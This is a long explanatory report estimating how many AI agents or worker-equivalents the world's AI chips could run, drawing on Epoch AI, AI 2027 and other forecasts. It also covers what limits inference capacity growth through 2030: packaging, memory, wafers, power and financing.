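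Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are personal judgements, and neuroscientists have no consensus.

An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. With the lower rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 have about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s in total:

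| FLOP/s per brain | Brains that 20 million H100-equivalents match | H100-equivalents needed to match 8 billion brains |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 billion | 80 million |
| 10^15 | 20 million | 8 billion |
| 10^17 | 200,000 | 800 billion |

Within Carlsmith's main range of estimates for the brain's computation, the chips could match anywhere from the population of a small city to a quarter of humanity. At 10^21 FLOP/s per brain, which Carlsmith doesn't rule out, they would match 20 people.

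The table also assumes that chips run at their full rated speed, which they rarely do. For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that chips serving models use 5% to 30% of their arithmetic capacity. At those rates, the figure in the middle row falls from 20 million brains to between 1 million and 6 million.

Memory, which a comparison in FLOP/s leaves out, could be a much tighter limit than arithmetic. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation whose synapses would have needed 10,000 terabytes of storage, so its creator had to regenerate the wiring at every step instead of storing it. At 80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, the whole stock has about 1.6 million terabytes of fast memory, enough for 160 such brains. A system that matched the brain's abilities without copying its anatomy might need far less.

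A more basic objection is that FLOP/s measure how fast a machine calculates, not what it can do. The same chips produce nonsense with an untrained model and useful work with a good one. Carlsmith accepts this and adds that the right software may be very hard to create.

Models also need not work the way brains do. Kimi K2.6 needs about 64 billion operations per token. To write 35 tokens per second, about ten times as fast as a narrator speaks, it needs:

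> 35 × 64 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This figure leaves out attention and the reading of the input, but it is about 450 times lower than Carlsmith's 10^15. The gap shows that dividing the world's FLOP/s by a brain's is a poor way to estimate how much text or office work the chips could produce. When Epoch AI tried this for OpenAI's chips, it got far fewer workers than it did by counting tokens. The gap doesn't show that the model is 450 times more efficient than a brain, because a brain also has to see, move and learn continuously.

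### Choosing a unit

Tokens are the right unit for questions about text, such as how much of what people read or hear could come from machines. The best human total to compare with here is the 1.6 billion tokens per second of speech, because it is based on recordings of real people. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens a day depends so heavily on an assumed thinking speed that it is useful only for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

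Hours of human work are a better unit than tokens for questions about jobs or economic output. Employers pay for finished tasks, and a task counts as the same number of hours however many tokens a model needs to complete it. The comparison should name the occupations it covers and include only tasks that the model can complete.

Estimates of the brain's computing power can help show whether the world has enough hardware to run a given number of brain-like systems, assuming someone had the software. But the estimates span a factor of 10,000, which is too wide a range to calculate how many human workers that hardware could match.

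Human reading speed also limits how much machine output people can check. A single copy of a model writing 35 tokens per second produces 126,000 tokens in an hour. At 238 words per minute, six or seven people would have to read without a break to keep up.

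## Estimates of how many AI workers the chips could run

Published estimates of how many AI workers the chips could run range from a few hundred thousand to 8 billion. They cover different amounts of hardware and count different things. Some analysts count copies of a model, each generating text at a set speed. Others count agents running at once, or worker-equivalents.

### Copies on the training chips

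Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a developer that has finished training could use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that the computing power needed to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The formula is:

> Copies = operations used in training ÷ (operations per second for each copy × seconds in a year)

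For example, with 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 per second for each copy:

> 10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3 × 10^7) ≈ 300 million copies

Both inputs describe a system that nobody had built. If the computing power needed for each copy is estimated from that of the brain, the number of copies is uncertain by a factor of thousands, even before counting any uncertainty about the chips.

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the researcher Tom Davidson as saying that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing 10 words per second. The chips used to train GPT-5 could run many more.

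A short calculation gives a similar number. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, because the system has to run the model forward and then work backward to adjust the weights. The size of the model therefore cancels out:

> Tokens per second = 3 × tokens in the training data ÷ seconds of training

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Ten words per second is about 13.3 tokens:

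> 3 × 10 trillion ÷ 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 million tokens per second
>
> 3.5 million ÷ 13.3 ≈ 260,000 copies

Chips usually do arithmetic less efficiently when they write text than when they train models, because writing depends so heavily on memory bandwidth, but the formula assumes equal efficiency. It also assumes that the copies spend no time reading, whereas a working agent processes far more text than it writes. Both assumptions make the formula overestimate the number of copies.

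The formula can also give too few copies, because a developer has more chips than its final training run uses. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, so the company's own chips could run far more copies. *Counting AGIs* bases its count on one training run. That may be reasonable, since rival firms will want the same chips and a government might withhold them on security grounds. But a company with human-level AI could earn enough from each copy to keep renting chips until no more were available.

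*Counting AGIs* also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected the chips used for training in about 2027 to run "millions of instances" at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a country of geniuses in a data center. His number of copies is in line with Davidson's, but the speed makes his claim much bigger. A million copies at 100 times human speed would do as many hours of thinking as 100 million people working around the clock.

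### OpenAI's digital workers in 2025

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5. Epoch first used two methods to estimate how many tokens the model produced per day.

They started from an estimate that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, for inference. At realistic utilization, these could do about 10^25 operations a day. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 has 50 billion to 300 billion active weights, which means 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token:

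> 10^25 ÷ (100 billion to 600 billion) ≈ 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day

The other method used traffic. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day. The analysts assumed 4,000 tokens per message, and a quarter as many tokens again through the API:

> 4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day

Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion. Their agreement is weaker support than it appears, because an average of 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words, is realistic only if it includes a lot of reasoning or earlier conversation. Epoch AI also cited Google's 35 trillion tokens a day as support, but that total very likely includes input.

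If each AI worker used 240,000 tokens a day, the equivalent of what a person processes in a working day, 19 trillion tokens a day could run 80 million workers. If each used the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 needs for a day's worth of METR's software tasks, the total would be 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI combined these results into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

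The blended estimate gives the software tasks most of the weight. Seven million workers correspond to 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, almost exactly the geometric midpoint of GPT-5's range. The thinking-speed method, which gives 80 million workers, seems mostly to have raised the top of the interval.

One comparison in the same article fits a higher estimate. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's chips matched only about 100,000 human brains in FLOP/s and called this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. But its estimate of 7 million digital workers is only about 60 to 70 times larger than 100,000. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million, so the comparison may be left over from a draft that relied more on thinking speed. Epoch AI also wrote that cheap AI could affect the jobs of "tens of millions of workers". That figure counts the people affected, and it is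 compatible with 7 million digital workers if each takes over part of several people's jobs.

For scale, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and the leading AI labs together employ on the order of 10,000 people. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is 40 times the labs' workforce.

### Fast copies and slow ones

AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in 2025, has far fewer copies than Amodei's upper figures, but each one is fast. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Each would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second, and together they would need only 6% of the company's compute. The forecast assumes large gains in algorithmic efficiency and relies mostly on chips specialised for inference.

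Counted by time, these copies would match about 210 million full-time workers, because they never stop:

> 1 million × 50 × (168 ÷ 40 hours a week) = 210 million

Counted by work done, the number depends on how many tokens a task takes. Five hundred words are about 667 tokens. If the copies needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did, an hour's worth of a person's work would take them between two and a half minutes and 25 minutes:

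> 100,000 ÷ 667 = 150 seconds
>
> 1,000,000 ÷ 667 ≈ 1,500 seconds

The speedup would then be 2.4 to 24 times instead of 50. A superintelligent system might well need fewer tokens than GPT-5, but the figure of 50 measures only how fast the system generates tokens, not how many the job takes.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal website 01.me, estimates that the world's computing capacity could support 6.8 million digital employees with today's technology, about 0.7% of the number of workers it compares them with. It then multiplies that count by 10 to 100 because models write code and documents much faster than people do, which gives an effective output equal to that of 68 million to 680 million people.

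The multiplier doesn't apply to other work. 01.me points out that an agent using ordinary desktop software has to click through menus and wait for windows to load, just as a person does. On OSWorld, a test of such tasks, the best agent in early 2026 succeeded 72.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people, but other research found that agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. The same 6.8 million agents could therefore do as much work as several hundred million people when writing first drafts, but less than 6.8 million people would when filling in forms.

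### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

The most recent estimate covers the whole industry. Epoch AI published it in October 2026 in Jason Li's report *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, which Li and Bye (2026) summarised in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

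The calculation starts with memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* gives the reason: in 2025 the four largest chip designers bought over 90% of the world's HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. Memory is therefore much closer to being the limit on how many AI chips the industry can make. Li projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027, converted them into the number of GB300s they could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each GB300 can run:

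> Agents = (memory shipped ÷ memory per GB300) × agents per GB300

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once with the leading models. The number depends strongly on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 million to 60 million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cheapest of the five models Li considered.

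An agent can run all 168 hours of the week, and a full-time employee works about 40:

> 33 million × 168 ÷ 40 ≈ 140 million full-time workers
>
> 171 million × 168 ÷ 40 ≈ 720 million
>
> 1.9 billion × 168 ÷ 40 ≈ 8 billion

Li and Bye round the middle figure to 700 million. They compare the results with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. By this count, even the agents that need the most compute would work more hours in total than all of those workers.

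The number of chips behind these totals can be inferred from the DeepSeek result. In Artificial Analysis' test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents, as Wccftech reported. If Li used that rate:

> 1.9 billion ÷ 57.5 ≈ 33 million GB300-equivalents

That is about 83 million H100-equivalents measured by 8-bit arithmetic, or roughly twice the total sold by autumn 2026, which is plausible for the end of 2027. It also means a single agent running a leading model would use between a fifth of a GB300 and a whole one. At the same rates, the 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could run 1.5 million to 8 million such agents, or 86 million agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro.

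Estimates based on HBM cover more kinds of AI chips than estimates based on sales, since nearly every kind needs HBM, including those missing from Epoch AI's sales data. But the figures for 2027 are forecasts, and memory is an imperfect measure of serving capacity. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, serves about 2.2 times as many requests as a GB300. Unless the VR200 also has about 2.2 times as much memory, converting total memory into an equivalent number of GB300s undercounts the agents that the newer chips could run.

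The number of agents a chip can run is harder to estimate for leading models than for DeepSeek's, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the size of their models. Li drew on both serving tests and the cost of an hour of agent work. But prices are a poor guide to hardware needs when profit margins are high. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in almost seven dollars for every dollar it spent on computing to serve paying customers.

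The headline numbers also assume that every chip runs agents, but Li and Bye use a much lower share when they estimate revenue. If 20% of the compute serves paying customers, the range falls to 7 million to 34 million agents, or 28 million to 144 million full-time workers. Li and Bye add that slow data center construction could delay the chips' use.

Their revenue estimate is a useful test of whether anyone would pay for so many agents. At current API prices, they calculate, that 20% would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers keep growing fivefold a year, their combined revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The implied price of an agent's time is:

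> Lowest: $2.6 trillion ÷ (20% × 171 million agents × 8,760 hours) ≈ $9 an hour
>
> Highest: $5.3 trillion ÷ (20% × 33 million agents × 8,760 hours) ≈ $92 an hour

At the top of that range, an agent would cost as much as a software engineer, and most employers wouldn't pay that for an agent that needs supervision. Prices are unlikely to stay that high. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, although customers have tended to move to better and more expensive models. Developers may cut prices to use all the chips' capacity, in which case there would be many agents but revenue would fall well short of trillions. Stewart treats demand as the open question, as do Li and Bye.

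### Why the results differ so much

The estimates are easiest to compare per chip. The next table converts each one to full-time workers on a 40-hour week, assuming the chips run nonstop. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers for OpenAI becomes 10 million, because full-time workers have weekends off. For comparison, the table also includes the blogger caseymilkweed's estimate that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour.

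| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Full-time workers | Workers per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | 480,000 | 10 million | 20 |
| caseymilkweed | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Li, leading models, through 2027 | 83 million | 140–720 million | 2–9 |
| Li, DeepSeek V4 Pro, through 2027 | 83 million | 8 billion | 96 |

Li's report gives a much higher estimate than the 7 million digital workers Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, reaching hundreds of millions, mostly because it counts about 170 times as much hardware. Per H100-equivalent, Li's estimate of agents running leading models is lower than Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers, even though the newer chips are better at serving agents. The most likely reason is that Epoch AI treated OpenAI's output as short chat messages, while an agent has a long context that takes up memory the whole time it runs.

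Within Li's report the hardware is the same, so the choice of model accounts for the difference. Other assumptions matter about as much:

| Change | Effect on the number of agents |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of a leading model | 11 to 58 times as many |
| 262,000 tokens of context instead of about 27,000 | about a fifth as many |
| 318 tokens per second for each agent instead of 72 | about 1/28 as many |
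| 20% of chips instead of all of them | a fifth as many |

The row on context is only a rough guide, because it compares the 57.5 agents in Artificial Analysis' test with the 12 requests that a GB300 could serve in an idealised calculation for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index uses the 262,000-token workload, so it would be more consistent to count agents on that workload too. On that basis, 33 million GB300s would run about 400 million agents with a model like Kimi K2.6, well below 1.9 billion.

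The row on speed comes from SemiAnalysis's tests of Kimi K3 on the GB300. When each user got 318 tokens per second instead of 72, total throughput fell to less than a sixth. Each agent also used more than four times as much of that throughput, so the number of agents fell even further. Slow agents therefore do more work in total, and AI 2027's fast copies are worth their extra cost only if getting an answer early matters, as it does in research where each step depends on the last. A count of agents is not very informative unless it also gives their speed.

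### Tokens in a day's work

To convert tokens to workers, an analyst has to decide how many tokens equal one day of a person's work. The available figures look very inconsistent unless input and output tokens are counted separately.

| Basis | Output tokens per day | All tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, eight hours of human work | 0.8–8 million | |
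| Agents on RE-Bench, one eight-hour run | 0.5 million | 30 million |
| Average Meta employee's use of AI | 1 million | 24 million |
| Average user of DeepSeek Harness | 0.3–2.3 million | 60 million |
| One agent writing for eight hours at 60 tokens per second | 1.7 million | 45–370 million |

DeepSeek Harness is an application for running agents. The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users* reports that Harness consumed about 92 trillion tokens a day in early November 2026, less than three months after its release. The output figures for Harness and in the last row assume that between one token in 26 and one in 214 is output. These ratios come from Epoch AI's example of agentic coding and SemiAnalysis' recorded sessions.

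Most of the output figures are between a few hundred thousand and a few million tokens. The totals are 20 to 200 times larger, mostly because they include the history that agents reread at every step.

Mixing the two columns gives absurd results. Dividing Harness's 92 trillion tokens by Epoch AI's 240,000 per worker would give 383 million workers, or about 250 for each Harness user. At 60 tokens per second, the average user's 60 million tokens correspond to one agent running for 1.3 to 11 hours a day. Harness, one of the fastest-growing agent services in the world, would then have 80,000 to 700,000 agents running at any moment. The chips shipped through 2027 could run thousands of times as many with DeepSeek's model.

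Even output varies widely around its average. Lee, in *AI’s memory boom faces a costly reality check*, mentions research in which the same model's token use on the same problem varied 30-fold, and the model couldn't predict it beforehand. Energy use also depends on how an agent works. Lee describes experiments at the Korean university KAIST with Llama 3.1 70B, in which an agent that kept reviewing and revising its answers used 136.5 times as much GPU energy as an ordinary chatbot reply. Exploring several solutions in parallel used less than half as much energy as revising and raised accuracy from 67% to 82%. Two companies with the same model and the same chips could therefore get very different amounts of work out of them.

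These figures also allow a rough count for the present stock. At the start of 2026, with 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the world's chips as actually used could probably produce 320 million to 650 million output tokens per second. Using GPT-5's token counts for METR's tasks:

> Low: 320 million × 86,400 seconds ÷ 8 million ≈ 3.5 million workers
>
> High: 650 million × 86,400 seconds ÷ 800,000 ≈ 70 million workers

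This original estimate combines the speed of one model with the token use of another, and it covers a day of software work that the model can complete. Reported world traffic at the time was about 195 million output tokens per second, on the same assumption about inputs. That would amount to between 2 million and 21 million workers if all of it had gone to useful tasks, but most of it surely had not.

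### What a worker-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate counts workers only "on the tasks that AIs are able to perform today". The restriction is necessary because no number of copies can replace a person at something the model can't do. But it makes "worker" a misleading name for the unit, since a person hired as a programmer also talks to customers, remembers last year's mistakes and notices when an assignment makes no sense. Seven million digital workers couldn't staff an ordinary company, though they could do 7 million days' worth of certain software tasks every day if there were that many to do.

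Li's count of agents doesn't have this restriction, but it doesn't measure finished work, so an agent stuck in a loop for an hour still adds an hour to the total. Li and Bye acknowledge that their comparison covers only working hours, that agents can work much faster than people, and that the quality of the work varies.

GPT-5's token counts allow a rough estimate of how much human work an agent could do in an hour. At 60 tokens per second, the agent would take between 28 minutes and 4.6 hours to do a task that takes a person an hour. When the agent succeeds, an hour of its time would equal 0.2 to 2.2 hours of human time. Counting it as one hour is a fair guess in the middle of that range. Applying the full range to Li's estimate of 140 million to 720 million workers widens it to between 30 million and 1.6 billion.

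Agents' success rate at real jobs is less clear than their test scores. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on work from its own offices. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, none of them met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and a model can miss that standard and still be very useful. But the result is direct evidence against treating an hour of a leading agent's time as an hour of a competent colleague's.

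Failures use up chips and also people's time. If a model succeeds with probability p and someone checks each attempt, the average finished task requires 1 ÷ p attempts and as many checks:

> Cost per finished task = (cost of one attempt + cost of one check) ÷ p

Epoch AI compares $1 to $10 for GPT-5 with $50 to $100 for an engineer who takes an hour to debug some code. Suppose the model succeeds half the time and the engineer needs 15 minutes to check each attempt. The cost per finished task becomes:

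> Low: ($1 + $12.50) ÷ 50% = $27
>
> High: ($10 + $25) ÷ 50% = $70

The saving shrinks from at least 80% to between 30% and 46%, and most of the remaining cost is the engineer's time. If each check takes half an hour, the saving disappears. Better models or automatic tests would help a lot, but cheaper tokens would hardly help. Lee therefore argues for judging AI hardware by its cost per successfully completed task rather than by the tokens it produces.

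At the scale of Li's estimate, there would be too few people to check the agents' work. If people spent only five minutes checking each hour of agent work, the 33 million to 171 million agents would need 12 million to 60 million full-time reviewers. The 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would need 665 million, nearly as many as the world's managers, professionals and technicians combined. Agents can check one another, and much routine output needs no review, so the supply of reviewers isn't a hard limit on the number of agents. But that many agents would have to run mostly without human review, and people would have to trust them enough to allow it.

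Epoch AI accepts that its digital workers can't do everything people do, but argues that the number will mean more as models take on more tasks. It suggests that the count could become a lower bound on AI's economic impact, since models will also do things no person can. They may also learn faster than a human workforce if millions of copies can pool what each one learns on the job. The argument about future tasks is sound as a forecast, but the number of workers today still depends on which tasks the analyst picked.

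A survey of 1,106 employed Americans that Epoch AI published with the polling firm Ipsos in August 2026 gives better evidence that AI is already substituting for some human work. One in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. The survey measures tasks that have moved to AI, which is closer to what employers care about than the number of sessions the chips could run at once. It doesn't show how many hours those tasks would have taken, so nobody can yet convert the result into a number of workers.

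Adding up workers also assumes that the work can be divided among them. Epoch AI's researchers have argued that the difficulty of splitting up a project and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. A hundred million agents would handle a hundred million separate customer requests more easily than they would build one large piece of software, but the worker-equivalent figure does not distinguish between the two.

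## How fast inference capacity can grow

Inference capacity grows when companies install more and better chips, and when developers find ways to get the same result with less computing. These two sources of growth need separate estimates because different things limit them. The falling price of AI is the usual measure of developers' efficiency gains, but it also includes some of the gains from chips.

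### Spending and chip performance

Sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. Higher spending must account for the rest:

> 2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.7-fold growth in spending a year

Company accounts point to a similar rate. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of June 1, 2026, capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, growing about 1.6-fold a year.

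Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. The average annual gain over a longer period is the same. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, or 1.49-fold a year over nine years.

### Packaging and memory

Making an AI chip requires advanced logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, all of which are scarce. Factories make processors on the wafers, which are silicon discs, and then cut them apart. A few memory makers supply the HBM. Advanced packaging joins the processor to the memory, and TSMC does nearly all of it for AI chips.

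Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and over 90% of its advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch's analysts multiplied the number of chips sold by the components each chip needs, then divided by world supply. They inferred the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue and estimates of wafer prices. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, their counts for the newest type of wafer are close to SemiAnalysis's, at 4% to 13% higher.

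Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) therefore limit growth before logic wafers do. An AI chip designer that wants more logic wafers can outbid the makers of phones and laptops, who use most of them. AI chips already use almost all advanced packaging and HBM, so getting more of either requires new production lines.

The 90% share doesn't prove a shortage, because few products other than AI chips use HBM or this kind of packaging, and the share would be high even if supply were plentiful. HBM supply is also more flexible than the figure suggests. HBM is made of stacked memory chips similar to those in ordinary computers, so memory makers can convert some of their ordinary production to HBM, although this makes memory more expensive for everyone else.

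Packaging capacity is growing fast, but more slowly each year. These are Epoch AI's figures, drawn from industry reports:

| End of year | Packaging capacity, wafers a month | Growth, from midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4× |

Average capacity in 2026 would be about 1.6 times the 2025 average. AI 2027 assumes that chips do 1.35 times as much computing per unit of silicon area each year. Together, these allow sales to grow about 2.1-fold in 2026, somewhat less than the recent 2.5-fold growth. Either TSMC expanded faster than the reports predicted or the newest chips provided more computing per wafer.

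The HBM market roughly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. By the last quarter of 2025 it was growing only about 1.5-fold a year. These figures are in dollars, so they reflect changes in both price and volume.

### Logic wafers and lithography

SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, expects a severe memory shortage first. By 2030, he expects the limit to be the supply of lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. These machines print circuit patterns on wafers, and only ASML makes the kind needed for the most advanced chips.

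A rough calculation supports the date. If computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each unit of silicon does 1.35 times as much, AI chips need about 1.85 times as much silicon every year. AI 2027 assumes that the supply of advanced wafers grows 15% a year, so AI's share of it would grow 1.6-fold:

> 12% in 2025 → 19% → 31% → 50% → 80% in 2029

AI chips would then need every advanced wafer in the world by about 2030. Shortages would start earlier, because phone and laptop makers will bid to keep their supply. Once AI chips use all the advanced wafers, their output can grow only as fast as chipmakers build new factories, and each factory needs ASML's machines.

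The result is sensitive to the 15% figure. Epoch AI's wafer counts add up to about 2.5 million in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, a 53% increase. If supply kept growing at that rate, AI chips wouldn't use it up until the mid-2030s. It probably won't, since part of the increase likely came from fuller use of existing factories. AI 2027 cites reports that some of these lines had been running at as little as 70% of capacity.

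AI 2027 expects wafer supply to limit chip production sooner than Patel expects. It forecasts that growth in chip production will fall from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold after 2027. Because chips would also become more efficient, the computing power sold would still grow about 1.7-fold a year.

### Power

A Stanford course page lists growth of 45% a year for chip production and 15% for energy capacity, and concludes that usable computing can grow by only 15% a year because energy is its slowest-growing input.

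Slow growth in the electricity supply does not limit AI while AI has room to take a larger share of it, and AI still uses a small share of the world's electricity. Epoch AI found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. AI 2027 forecasts 50 gigawatts of power for AI in the United States at the end of 2027, which is only about 3.5% of the country's projected generating capacity.

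Patel thinks power will not be a problem in the United States and expects the country to add about 20 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of the interview, lists gas plants, nuclear restarts and grid upgrades as the sources. Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2026* (2026) points to an Epoch AI article that also argues the country can generate enough electricity.

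Patel's 20 gigawatts can be compared with chip sales. A GB200 supplies 2.5 H100-equivalents for about 2,090 watts:

> 20 gigawatts ÷ 2,090 watts × 2.5 ≈ 24 million H100-equivalents

If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, to about 32 million H100-equivalents, and the United States again receives 72% of them, it will need power for 23 million. Power and chips are therefore arriving at about the same rate, with little spare power. A late grid connection or a shortage of turbines could easily leave some chips idle, but this is weak evidence that power will cap the total.

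Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so most sites running at the end of 2028 will need to be under construction by the end of 2026. The largest known project is Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest site.

### Money

The Information presents capital as the main bottleneck. It cites Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and the consultancy McKinsey's projection that data center demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Building all of that would cost almost $7 trillion. The outlet drew on a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that depend heavily on outside financing, so capital would look scarcer to them than to Google.

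Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) used Anthropic as a test case and reached the opposite conclusion, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Anthropic's spending since then fits that view. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year.

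AI shares then fell, and by November 5, 2026 the Nasdaq Composite was about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters listed financing and the returns on AI spending among investors' worries.

The fall will probably have little effect on capacity before 2028, because companies have already committed much of the money. Patel says a large part of Google's $180 billion budget for 2026 goes to data centers for 2027 and to deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. The fall could affect capacity after 2028 more, because companies still have to raise most of the money for it.

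Money must become a limit eventually if the trend continues. Patel puts investment across the whole supply chain on the order of $1 trillion in 2026. At 1.7-fold growth a year:

> $1 trillion × 1.7^4 ≈ $8 trillion in 2030

That is about a quarter of the present US economy every year, and only a very large increase in AI revenue could pay for it. Memory and packaging look like the tightest limits through 2027, but lithography or funding could become the main limit by 2030. Funding is the hardest to forecast because it depends on what investors believe.

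### AI 2027's forecast and the years to 2030

AI 2027's compute forecast, published in April 2025, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. It uses essentially the same conversion as Epoch AI, so the two series are comparable.

| End of year | AI 2027, millions of H100-equivalents | Estimated from sales, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1.6 |
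| 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 18 | about 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | about 40 by autumn, on course for about 50 |
| 2027 | 100 | |

The first two rows cover a period before the forecast came out. The figures in those rows differ partly because Epoch AI omits chips sold before 2022 and some companies' early sales. Only the later rows test the forecast, which has been too low so far. It predicted that the stock would reach 40 million at the end of 2026, but sales reached that level about a quarter earlier.

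Higher spending may be the reason. AI 2027 forecast $600 billion of spending on AI data centers in 2026. Patel gives the same figure for Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft alone, though some of that money is for later years.

The forecast of 100 million now looks cautious. If sales stayed at their 2026 level for another year, the total would rise from 52 million at the end of 2026 to 84 million. Sales need to grow only 1.5-fold to reach 100 million on time. The next table is an original projection that extends this calculation to 2030, without subtracting retired chips.

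| Yearly growth in sales | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 100 million | 170 million | 440 million |
| 2× | 120 million | 240 million | 1.0 billion |
| 2.5× | 130 million | 330 million | 2.1 billion |

Sales would grow 1.5-fold a year if spending stopped growing and chips kept improving at the present rate. Growth of 2-fold a year is close to the limit implied by the packaging figures, and 2.5-fold would continue the recent trend.

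By the end of 2028, the highest figure is only about twice the lowest. The figures for 2030 are much less certain, and the upper two look too high because of the power they would require. Extending AI 2027's trend in energy efficiency gives about 300 watts per H100-equivalent in 2030. At that rate, a billion H100-equivalents would need 300 gigawatts, almost twice McKinsey's figure of 156, and 2.1 billion would need over 600. The lowest figure would need about 130 gigawatts.

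A single lab can grow faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. This difference in growth rates can't last long, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together already use 20% to 30% of the running chips.

### The falling cost of a fixed level of performance

The second source of growth is efficiency. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023:

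> 1 ÷ 0.53^4 ≈ 13-fold a year

In their report, Luke Emberson and David Roodman used five benchmarks: competition mathematics, the harder problems of FrontierMath, PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), chess puzzles and puzzles from an unfamiliar game. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that they looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. They compared the full cost of an answer, which depends on how many tokens the model used as well as the price per token.

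In one example, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question. By comparison, the price of computing fell about 1.5-fold a year between 1940 and 2001.

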